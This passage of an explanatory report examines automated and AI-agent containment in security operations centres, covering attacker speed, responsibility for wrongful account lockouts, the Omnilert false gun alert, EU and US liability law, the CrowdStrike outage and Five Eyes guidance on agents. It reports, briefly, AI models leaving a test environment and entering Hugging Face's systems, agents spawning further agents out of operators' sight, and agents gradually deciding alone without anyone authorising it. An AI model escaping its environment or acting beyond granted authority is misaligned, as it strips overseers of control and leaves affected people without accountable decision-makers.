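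Some thefts are still too quick for any analyst to stop. In one case, the group that CrowdStrike calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, according to the company's threat hunting report. In another intrusion CrowdStrike describes, the theft began within four minutes of first access.

### Is a human response too slow?

Vendors stress the need for speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". Palo Alto Networks wants SOCs to contain threats at machine speed. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash". CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Google all sell products on the promise of a faster response, so they benefit if customers believe that people are too slow. Their measurements may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason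 to look at which ones they choose to emphasise.

Others are calmer about the threat. Yagub Rahimov, an AI security expert quoted in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), thinks human-led defences may struggle against coordinated AI attacks but sees no need to panic. Sophos, also a vendor, found only one indisputable use of generative AI by an attacker in its cases, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. It doesn't think AI has meaningfully changed how companies should defend their networks.

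Some people also worry about the automatic response itself. In *Assume Autonomy*, Ferguson (2026) warns that defensive systems could make decisions too quickly for people to control. Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners who, as they delegate more to LLMs, worry less about false positives and more about attacks that everyone misses because they trusted the model. These practitioners also felt that competition left them little choice about adopting LLMs.

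The two sides are often talking about different actions. Locking an account has so little downside that it is worth doing at 8%, even if the thief is slow. Snarky Spider's five-minute theft began with a hijacked account, so a prompt lock might have stopped it. The company can decide on actions like this without knowing how fast the average intruder is.

Whether to isolate the payment server automatically depends heavily on how fast intruders work. With an alert that is 62% likely to be real, acting at once is better than waiting ten minutes only if an intruder would do more than about $123,000 of damage in that time. If some intruders did the full $300,000 of damage within ten minutes and the rest did none, about four in ten would have to be that fast. If only one in ten were, the average loss would be the $30,000 in the example, and the company should wait. A few very fast intrusions therefore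 don't justify isolating the server automatically. Palo Alto Networks' figure of 72 minutes suggests that far fewer than four in ten intruders steal data within ten minutes of getting in, although a late alert would leave less time to respond.

That balance could change. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes how an autonomous system carried out an entire intrusion into an AI infrastructure platform. If such attacks become common, more of the damage will occur in the first ten minutes.

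Even then, the need for speed is mainly an argument for automation, and a script can provide that by locking an account as soon as the log record arrives. Google's investigating agent takes about 60 seconds for a typical analysis, and Microsoft's system took 128 seconds to isolate the computer at QNET. Both would have been too slow to stop the 27-second breakout. AI is worth that delay when it makes the decision accurate enough to justify an expensive action, as with the payment server.

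A SOC can check the most important number against its own history by recording, for each past incident, when the alert fired, when an analyst responded, and what the intruder did in between.

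## Where does responsibility go when no person made the decision?

A company that locks every account with an 8% chance of being hijacked knows it will lock out about 100 innocent employees a day. Somebody decided this was worth it, and any of those employees can ask who. If a script locked the account, the answer includes the person who wrote the condition for locking it. If an AI agent locked it, several people made decisions that led to the lock, but none of them decided what would count as grounds for locking this account.

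### The same mistake by script and by agent

Suppose the Dublin employee's traffic goes through her client's gateway in Warsaw, as before, and at 09:20 the travel script locks her account. The ticket shows which condition was true, and the version history shows who wrote it and who approved it. An investigator can look for the mistake. The author may not have thought about gateways, or the approver may have accepted the rule without testing it on old sign-ins. The rule might also have been sensible but the input wrong, because whoever arranged the gateway didn't tell the security team.

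None of these people decided to lock out this employee, whose sign-ins met a condition they had chosen. But they could have tested that condition on past sign-ins, which would have shown that it locks out people who connect through VPNs and gateways.

Now suppose an agent handles the alert. The security chief has signed a table, like the one Zeltser recommends, that lets the agent lock ordinary accounts without approval. An engineer has connected it to the account system and written the instruction "Contain accounts that look stolen". A vendor has supplied the model. At 09:25 the agent finds that the second sign-in came from a rented server, searches the helpdesk tickets for an explanation, finds none and disables the account. A colleague files the ticket about the Polish gateway at 09:30.

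The chief, the engineer and the vendor all acted in advance, as the script's author did, but they decided less. The script's author defined what counts as a suspicious sign-in, while the chief and the engineer decided only to leave the judgment to the agent. The agent made that judgment at 09:25, using evidence that neither of them had seen.

| Question | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose? | The author and approver chose the condition that locked her out | The chief chose to let the agent judge; no person chose the grounds |
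| Who could have known? | Anyone who tested the rule on past sign-ins | Testers could estimate how often the agent would be wrong, but not that it would be wrong about her |
| Who could have stopped it? | The approver, before the rule went live | The chief, by withholding authority, or an analyst who happened to be watching |
| Who can explain it? | Anyone who can read the rule and the ticket | An investigator with a full log can establish what the agent read, but not so easily why it decided as it did |

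When the company switches from the script to the agent, it loses a person who chose the grounds for acting and a reason that others can verify. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that people in his field used to be able to explain how they reached a conclusion, and now have only "I got from A to B and that's it". The company doesn't lose a last-minute check, because nobody is present to stop the script at 09:20 either.

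The comparison also assumes that somebody granted the agent its authority, which may not be the case. A SOC manager told the same researchers that analysts might start by reviewing everything an LLM produces, find that it works, and begin skipping reviews because that is easier. The model could then make more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Officially, the SOC would still require human approval. If the agent then locked out the wrong person, there would be no record of anyone authorizing it to decide alone.

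### The executive, the vendor and the analyst

An American security chief asked Thurner and colleagues, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. The chief added that a customer who lost files to ransomware because of an LLM's mistake wouldn't care about the technology and would want accountability.

Of these candidates, the executive who granted the authority has the most control. She couldn't foresee this particular lock, but she could find out roughly how often the agent locks the wrong account, restrict it to actions that are easy to undo, and withdraw its authority the next morning. In the practitioner's essay *Don't Anoint the Agents*, Trent (2026) argues that no board, regulator or victim will accept "the model decided" as an answer. He wants a named owner, and a log of what the agent saw,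 what it planned, which tool it called and who could let it continue. Naming an owner isn't much use without the log, because the executive needs the log to explain what happened.

Vendors tend to place responsibility closer to the user. Matusek, who directs AI strategy at the security software company Genetec, writes in *Responsible AI in Security* that "the ultimate responsibility remains with humans". He mainly means the security operators who make judgment calls under pressure. Customers sometimes place responsibility with the vendor instead. An engineer whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that a biased model might overlook rare attacks, but felt that this was "really not up to us", because another company had supplied the model and its training data.

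The customer and the vendor can both have a point about the same mistake. In the gateway case, the customer can complain that the model treated a rented server as proof of theft. The vendor can reply that nobody had recorded the gateway where the agent could find it. About half of the practitioners in the interviews blamed unreliable output on missing context of this kind, which the SOC is responsible for supplying.

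The analyst on duty usually has the least control. If an agent handles 2,000 alerts during her eight-hour shift and she has to watch all of them, she has about 14 seconds for each. If an alert the agent closed turns out to be an intrusion, the records will show that she was on duty and didn't object.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, despite having little control over what it did, and the system and its makers keep their reputation. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both focused more on the operators' errors than on the systems that had given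 them confusing information.

Interview participants listed several human factors that lead analysts to rely too much on LLMs, including feeling less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. The practitioners were describing themselves and their colleagues, and nobody measured the effect. Still, their accounts give some reason to doubt that an analyst will check more carefully because she knows she will take the blame, as companies might argue in defense of the arrangement. If the participants are right, the company will hold the analyst to account for decisions she doesn't regard as hers, and naming her as responsible for the shift won't make her more careful.

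### The responsibility gap

The remaining possibility is that nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for this long before LLMs, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people normally hold an operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes. If the brakes fail when the operator applies them, people hold the manufacturer responsible instead, because the operator no longer had enough control over the machine. But a machine that learns from experience can work exactly as designed and still do something that neither its operator nor its manufacturer could have predicted. Matthias argues that neither had enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

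The argument relies on two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had enough control over what happened, which Kiener calls the control condition in *AI and Responsibility*, and must have been in a position to know about it, which he calls the epistemic condition. In the gateway case, the security chief seems to meet neither condition at 09:25, because she wasn't controlling the agent and had never heard of the gateway.

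But she met both conditions earlier, when she signed the table. She controlled whether the agent could lock accounts, and she knew, or could have found out, that it would sometimes lock the wrong one. Someone who lends a car to a bad driver can likewise be partly responsible for an accident they couldn't predict. Matthias's argument is much weaker if responsibility can attach to the decision to delegate, and not only to the particular decision.

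Kiener reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Matthias. He accepts that AI systems are hard to control and understand, and that this makes responsibility difficult to settle, but he thinks the difficulty is that many people are responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also rejects the idea that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap. The gateway case fits Kiener's description fairly well, since the chief, the engineer, the vendor and whoever failed to record the gateway all contributed. The employee may still feel as if no one is responsible, because each of the four can send her to another.

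The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias as claiming that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Put as a matter of degree, the claim is easier to accept, and a company can apply it to its own agents. People keep a good deal of control over an agent that is only allowed to cancel sessions and whose actions an analyst can reverse within minutes, but much less over one that can disable every account in the company overnight.

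Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into several problems that need different remedies. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affected, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next mistake. A good log helps with the explanation, but it won't make a tired analyst feel responsible for the agent's decisions.

### Delegating to staff and accepting blame in advance

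Defenders of AI agents can reply that companies have always delegated decisions to employees whose choices they can't predict. A SOC manager who lets an experienced analyst lock accounts doesn't know which accounts the analyst will lock next month, but people are still responsible for any mistakes. The analyst answers for the decision, and the manager answers for choosing, training and supervising the analyst.

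This is a good reply to the claim that unpredictability alone excuses the person who delegates. The manager can also test an agent on 3,000 old alerts before giving it any authority, which no employer does with a new analyst, so her excuse that she couldn't have known is weaker.

The reply doesn't cover the analyst's own share of responsibility. An analyst who locks the wrong account can explain why, apologise, remember the mistake and, at worst, lose the job. When an agent replaces the analyst, the manager keeps the same share, but no employee is left to take the rest. Retraining or replacing the model may prevent the same mistake, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the decision. Unless the manager also takes on the analyst's share, nobody does.

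If an analyst locks the wrong account, the manager has made at most one bad decision to delegate. It is less clear how much blame she deserves when an agent that had passed every test locks out many users at once, as in the example of the switch to a new VPN service.

Another reply is that someone can volunteer to take responsibility. In a 2015 article about military robots, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, even if that agreement was the person's only causal link to them. A security chief could do the same by signing a statement that she will answer for whatever the agent does.

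With such a promise, the locked-out employee knows whom to call, the helpdesk knows whose budget pays for the lost morning, and the analyst on duty knows that she won't be blamed. The promise works best when the chief knows what she is accepting. If tests suggest that the agent will lock out about five innocent people a day, she can staff a telephone line that restores accounts within minutes. Without an estimate of these errors, or of the risk of a mass lockout, she is accepting responsibility for an unknown amount of harm.

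A chief's promise to accept the risk also means little if the chief can't switch the agent off because the company has dismissed the analysts who would have to take over. That chief is another crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they can't control. The person who accepts the risk is seldom the one harmed. An analyst who favours automatic action told Thurner and colleagues that an accidental lock is "not a big deal" because an administrator can undo it the next day. An employee with a contract to send that afternoon would probably disagree, but she had no say in whether to accept the risk.

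### The gun alarm at Kenwood High School

A false alarm at a Maryland school shows how responsibility can become dispersed even when people review an AI system's reports. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's AI software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged an object in his hand, and within 20 minutes police were pointing guns at him.

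Omnilert's software sends what it flags to the company's monitoring staff, not to the police. The staff check it and pass on anything that looks like a weapon to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the school system's safety department then validates or cancels the alert, and only a validated alert should lead to a call to the police. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The table combines the school system's timeline with Omnilert's account of its part.

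| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | Judged that the image resembled a gun and forwarded it |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the original alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
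| Soon afterwards | The resource officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer | Arrived to deal with "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

By the time officers set out, they had received a report of a person with a weapon. They handcuffed and searched Allen and found no gun. Early news reports focused on him, but he and three friends now allege that the officers forced all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

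The software's mistaken gun alert involved more than the appearance of Allen's bag of crisps. An Omnilert spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated, attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of his hand. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Allen is Black. The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the system, but Allen's grandfather rejects that conclusion.

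This kind of error was common. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school system required a call to the police. By these figures, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects needed the police. Lawyers for the students describe more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some of those alerts were for replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look.

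Because so many alerts are false alarms, a cancellation has to reach everybody who saw the alert, and this one didn't. Fifteen people received the notification, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the inspector general's report. The principal opened the alert on a phone, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that doing so could lead a user to overlook the text message with the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she had tried to reach the safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

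Each organisation then defended its own part. Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". The police said officers responded appropriately to the information they had. A spokeswoman for the school system first said the principal followed protocol, and later clarified that administrators should deal directly with the central security staff.

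Omnilert's defence is accurate, but it covers only the process up to the alert's cancellation. That process was to have people check the alert, and they corrected the mistake within two minutes. The police may also be right about the information they had, although one of their own representatives had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

The four questions about the locked account have clearer answers here. The principal chose to report the alert, and the officers chose to draw their guns. Three officials knew there was no gun. Either the principal or the resource officer could have stopped the response by confirming the alert's status. The timeline explains most of what happened. People made every decision after the software's first one, so there is no gap of the kind Matthias described, and the case looks much more like Kiener's abundance.

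The principal is the obvious candidate for the crumple zone, but she only partly fits. Unlike an analyst with 14 seconds per alert, she took the step that brought the police. But the school system had sent her an alert that she wasn't responsible for judging, in a format that could hide that it had been canceled. The school system said it had trained its principals, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance records. Charles County, also in Maryland, used the same software but sent alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives.

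The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app in place of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police have it, which is harder to fix with training. A SOC can have the same problem. If an analyst restores the Dublin employee's account but the original alert stays open in another team's queue, a colleague on the next shift may lock it again.

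On 17 November 2026 the four students sued nearly everyone involved. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, lists Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials as defendants. The students accuse the police of unlawful searches, the school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using such systems until it has proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

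Omnilert also faces a suit over the opposite error. In January 2025 its software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville when a student opened fire, and it raised no alert beforehand. In May 2026 an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* and Matthews. Omnilert has said that the gunman wasn't close enough to the cameras. In this case the company can't blame a human reviewer, because nobody received an alert to review. The claims in both suits remain unproven.

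## Whom do the law and official guidance hold responsible?

Judges in the Omnilert suits can assign liability without settling whether autonomous systems create a responsibility gap. A statute can name who answers for a failure, and courts can apply existing contract and negligence law to AI. No court seems to have ruled yet on an AI agent that locked the wrong account or isolated the wrong server. For now, companies have to rely on laws written for broader purposes and on non-binding guidance.

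| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Binding through each member state's own law | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (EU) | Binding since January 2025 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | Binding since 2018 | Organisations that process personal data |
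| AI Act (EU) | In force, with the duties for high-risk systems postponed | Companies that supply or use AI systems |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | New version covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software makers |
| Disclosure rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (US) | Binding; adopted in 2023 | Companies listed on US stock markets |
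| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Advice | Organisations that build, sell or use AI agents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft of voluntary guidance | Any organisation |

### Boards answer for security in the EU

Article 20 of NIS2 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Member states must make it possible to hold that body liable if the organisation breaches the directive's security requirements, which include handling incidents and checking suppliers. Members of the management body must also take training so that they can judge the risks. Each country decides how the liability works, so members may face different consequences in different countries.

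DORA assigns responsibility more directly. Article 5 gives a financial firm's management body the "ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's information technology risks. Under Article 28, a firm remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys technology services from someone else. A bank's board therefore can't avoid responsibility by telling its regulator that a vendor's model made the decision.

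Under both laws, the board's exposure comes from its earlier choices about how much authority to give the agent, how to test it first, and whether anyone could switch it off. Neither law makes directors liable for every wrongful lock, and one locked-out employee is unlikely to amount to a breach. The argument that the security chief answers for signing the table of permissions is similar, but the law places the duty on the board, above the chief.

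DORA also shows that European legislators accept automatic containment in principle. Under Article 9, a financial firm's network protections may include automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during an attack. The article doesn't specify whether a script or a model should trigger them.

### When a lockout counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives the employee the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The article doesn't mention AI, and it could cover both the travel script and the agent because both decide without a person.

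Whether a lockout is significant enough depends mainly on what the account is for and how long the lock lasts. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, it matters whether a decision has prolonged or permanent effects and whether it excludes people. An hour without work email is probably not significant enough. A bank that froze a customer's account for a week, or a platform that locked out a freelancer who earns a living through it, would find it much harder to argue that the effect was insignificant.

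Putting an analyst at the end of the process doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI system's verdict that an account is stolen might count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it.

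Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, mentions the security and reliability of a service as a purpose for which a law may authorise them. A general duty to handle incidents, like the one in NIS2, is probably not specific enough to authorise them. A company relying on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. The security chief's telephone line for restoring accounts could meet this requirement.

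The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. The company can explain the script's decision by providing two conditions and two log records. If the agent made the decision, the company has a record of what it read and a stated reason that may not be the real cause, which could make a significant lockout harder to defend.

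In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the same decision.

### Why the AI Act leaves out many security tools

The AI Act's heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as water, electricity or major digital networks. A tool that can disconnect a power company's computers might seem to fall into this category.

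Under Recital 55, however, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components, which the recital describes as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the binding articles. Since Annex III also has no separate category for security software, many agents that triage alerts and lock accounts probably aren't subject to the high-risk duties.

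The word "solely" narrows the exclusion, so a product that also controls a building's fire doors couldn't easily claim it. An agent can also become high-risk through another category, such as AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A system that continuously scores each employee for suspected disloyalty is much closer to that category than one that locks a hijacked account.

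The duties do not yet apply even to systems that qualify. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery.

### What product liability covers

In the EU, a manufacturer can be liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Manufacturers remain liable for defects introduced by updates under their control, and they can't exclude this liability by contract. When a product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume one if the claimant shows that it is likely.

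That would help someone injured by an opaque model, but the directive doesn't let companies claim. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. They can't claim for financial losses, such as lost sales or wages, unless these result from one of those kinds of harm.

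If an agent wrongly isolates a shop's payment server, the shop loses only money, so it has to rely on its contract with the vendor. If the agent isolates a hospital's medication system and a patient receives the wrong dose, the patient might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer. The Dublin employee who lost a morning has no claim under this directive. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

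### Contract, negligence and disclosure in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when an AI system makes a bad security decision, so three older bodies of law mostly determine this. The contract between the vendor and the customer usually applies first. Security vendors commonly cap what they will pay, often at a multiple of the customer's fees, and exclude indirect losses such as missed sales.

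Someone who has no contract, or who wants more than the contract allows, can sue for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Most states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. This restriction, called the economic loss rule, rests on the idea that companies that could have negotiated over a risk should be held to what they agreed. A company sued over its agent would want records of how it tested the agent, because the dispute is likely to be about whether it was reasonable to give the agent that much authority.

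Disclosure rules govern what a company must tell investors, but they don't determine who compensates a victim. Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must also describe each year how its board oversees cybersecurity risks. When it adopted the rules, the commission noted that an accidental event can count as an incident, so a company might have to report a serious enough error by its own defences.

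### The CrowdStrike outage

The best available test of these rules is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, although it involved no decision by an AI system. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor watches for attacks and runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. That day, the company sent customers a small configuration file describing new attack behaviour for the sensor to look for. The file required 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it wasn't supposed to use, and Windows crashed.

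CrowdStrike's investigation found several missed chances to catch the mistake. The program that checked new files had a fault and approved this one. Earlier files of the same type had worked because none depended on the 21st value. CrowdStrike also sent such files to all its customers at once instead of trying them on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

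Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The outage hit banks, hospitals and airlines. Delta took longer to recover than any other US airline. According to ASIS International, Delta estimated that it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* reports that Delta had to reset 40,000 servers manually.

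Nobody disputed that the update was faulty, but Delta and CrowdStrike disagreed about how much CrowdStrike owed. Delta put its loss at $500 million, while a lawyer for CrowdStrike put the company's liability at less than $10 million, according to the Associated Press's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). The gap comes largely from the contract. NBC Philadelphia reports that the contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and caps damages, and that CrowdStrike accused Delta of trying to get around those terms.

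Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, alleging gross negligence, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. That allegation matters because Georgia courts generally won't let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta also claimed computer trespass, alleging that CrowdStrike had installed the update without its knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replied that the economic loss rule barred these claims. According to TechRadar's *Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to go ahead after okay from Judge*, Delta answered that CrowdStrike had duties under trespass law and cybersecurity standards, independent of the contract.

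CrowdStrike also blamed Delta for the length of the disruption. Both CrowdStrike and Microsoft pointed to what they called Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. So the companies disagreed about who had caused the later cancellations as well as who should pay for them.

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. According to Gizmodo, she noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the error. The ruling doesn't mean she accepted the allegation, because at this stage a Georgia court dismisses a claim only if it is certain that the claimant couldn't win.

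News reports interpreted the ruling differently. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) said Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasised the claims that were dismissed and suggested that the contract would cap any damages. More than two years after the outage, the case is still undecided. CrowdStrike's report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 lists it as in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence.

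People with no contract with CrowdStrike have had less success in court. Airline passengers sued the company over delayed and cancelled flights, and a federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that stops states from regulating airline services, overrode their claims. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the dismissal in May without giving detailed reasons. *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the passengers then asked the full court to reconsider. Their claims against Delta have gone a little further, and a federal judge revived some of them in January 2026 (Caulder, 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

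CrowdStrike's investors also lost their suit, which alleged that executives had misled them before the outage. The judge found too little to suggest a motive to mislead or severe recklessness, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). Shareholders therefore can't count on disclosure law to compensate them for an ordinary engineering failure.

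Insurance paid some victims sooner, but it also led to a dispute. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that seven of United's insurers paid for its losses and that United is suing another, Homesite, over a $5 million share. Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

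CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report, and its later quarterly report together show about $196 million in outage-related expenses by the end of April 2026, after expected insurance payments. Most of this was spent dealing with the consequences, not on compensation awarded by a court.

Many of these obstacles would remain if an AI agent, rather than a faulty file, had caused the damage. The contract would still cap the vendor's liability, and purely financial losses would still be hard to recover outside the contract. Carelessness would probably be harder to prove. Delta can point to a particular file and argue that one test on one computer would have exposed the error. If an agent passed 3,000 test cases and then isolated the wrong server, the customer would have no such missing test to point to. It would have to argue that the vendor tested the wrong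 cases or exaggerated what the agent could safely do, and the vendor would reply that the customer chose how much authority to grant.

### What the security agencies advise

A lawyer can use official guidance in court as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, but the guidance doesn't determine who is liable. The most detailed advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published in May 2026.

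The agencies treat accountability as a security risk in its own right, because an agent's design can hide what caused an action. Agents may start extra tasks, create further agents or pass work along a chain that operators can't fully see. In the guidance's example, several agents work together to approve payments, and one payment is wrong. One agent planned the work, another retrieved the information and a third carried out the payment. Each had only some of the information, and the separate logs don't show where the mistake began.

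Recording more doesn't automatically help investigators. The agencies warn that agents' logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, so investigators may struggle to find what matters. Some tools also act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors. The agencies recommend a single audit log for everything that agents send one another, and they want agents to be unable to alter logs. They also tell organisations to define legal accountability in their policies and assign responsibility for errors, but they don't say whether it should go to the vendor, the executive or the analyst.

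The guidance comes closest to the sceptic's position in its advice on repetitive work. The agencies advise considering "a full spectrum of solutions", including dropping tasks of little value, because the alternatives may be less risky than an agent. They don't specifically recommend scripts, but a readable rule like the travel script could be one such alternative.

In July 2026, after AI models had left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate issued further advice on its own. This advice was noticeably more positive about defence, calling agents a potential "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". The Directorate recommended starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and widening an agent's autonomy and permissions as confidence grows. It also said that people should still approve high-impact actions and that organisations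 should be able to reverse an agent's actions.

NIST has not finished its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. A preliminary draft, released in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026. By mid-November it had renamed the project the *Cyber SI Profile* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), but the project's page still listed only the preliminary draft and gave its status as reviewing comments.

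### Is containment a low-risk task?

The Five Eyes agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with using them for containment, since containment interrupts the work of people and machines. The agencies want a human to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets and outgoing network traffic. Isolating a payment server would clearly need approval under that guidance.

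Locking one ordinary account is a less clear case. The guidance tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and a lock that costs $100 and takes a minute to undo rates well on impact and reversibility. But the permission an agent needs to lock one account may cover every account in the company, so granting it can be risky even when a single lock is not. An organisation that follows the July advice could begin by letting the agent cancel sessions, then let it lock ordinary accounts, and keep administrators' accounts out of its reach.

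Requiring an agent to ask a person before it locks an account also carries a risk, because a thief as fast as Snarky Spider may finish before anyone answers. The advice on agents doesn't stop the company from using a script to lock the account immediately, then having the agent investigate and recommend whether to restore access. But software isn't low-risk just because it has no AI agent, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

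## Does a human approver solve the problem?

Security agencies want people to approve an agent's high-impact actions, and most of the security professionals in Darktrace's survey already require approval before AI acts. Approval only helps if the approver notices when the agent is wrong. In experiments, people who check a machine's suggestions miss some of its mistakes, and how many they miss depends on who is checking and how much work it takes to disagree.

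### Approving, supervising and auditing

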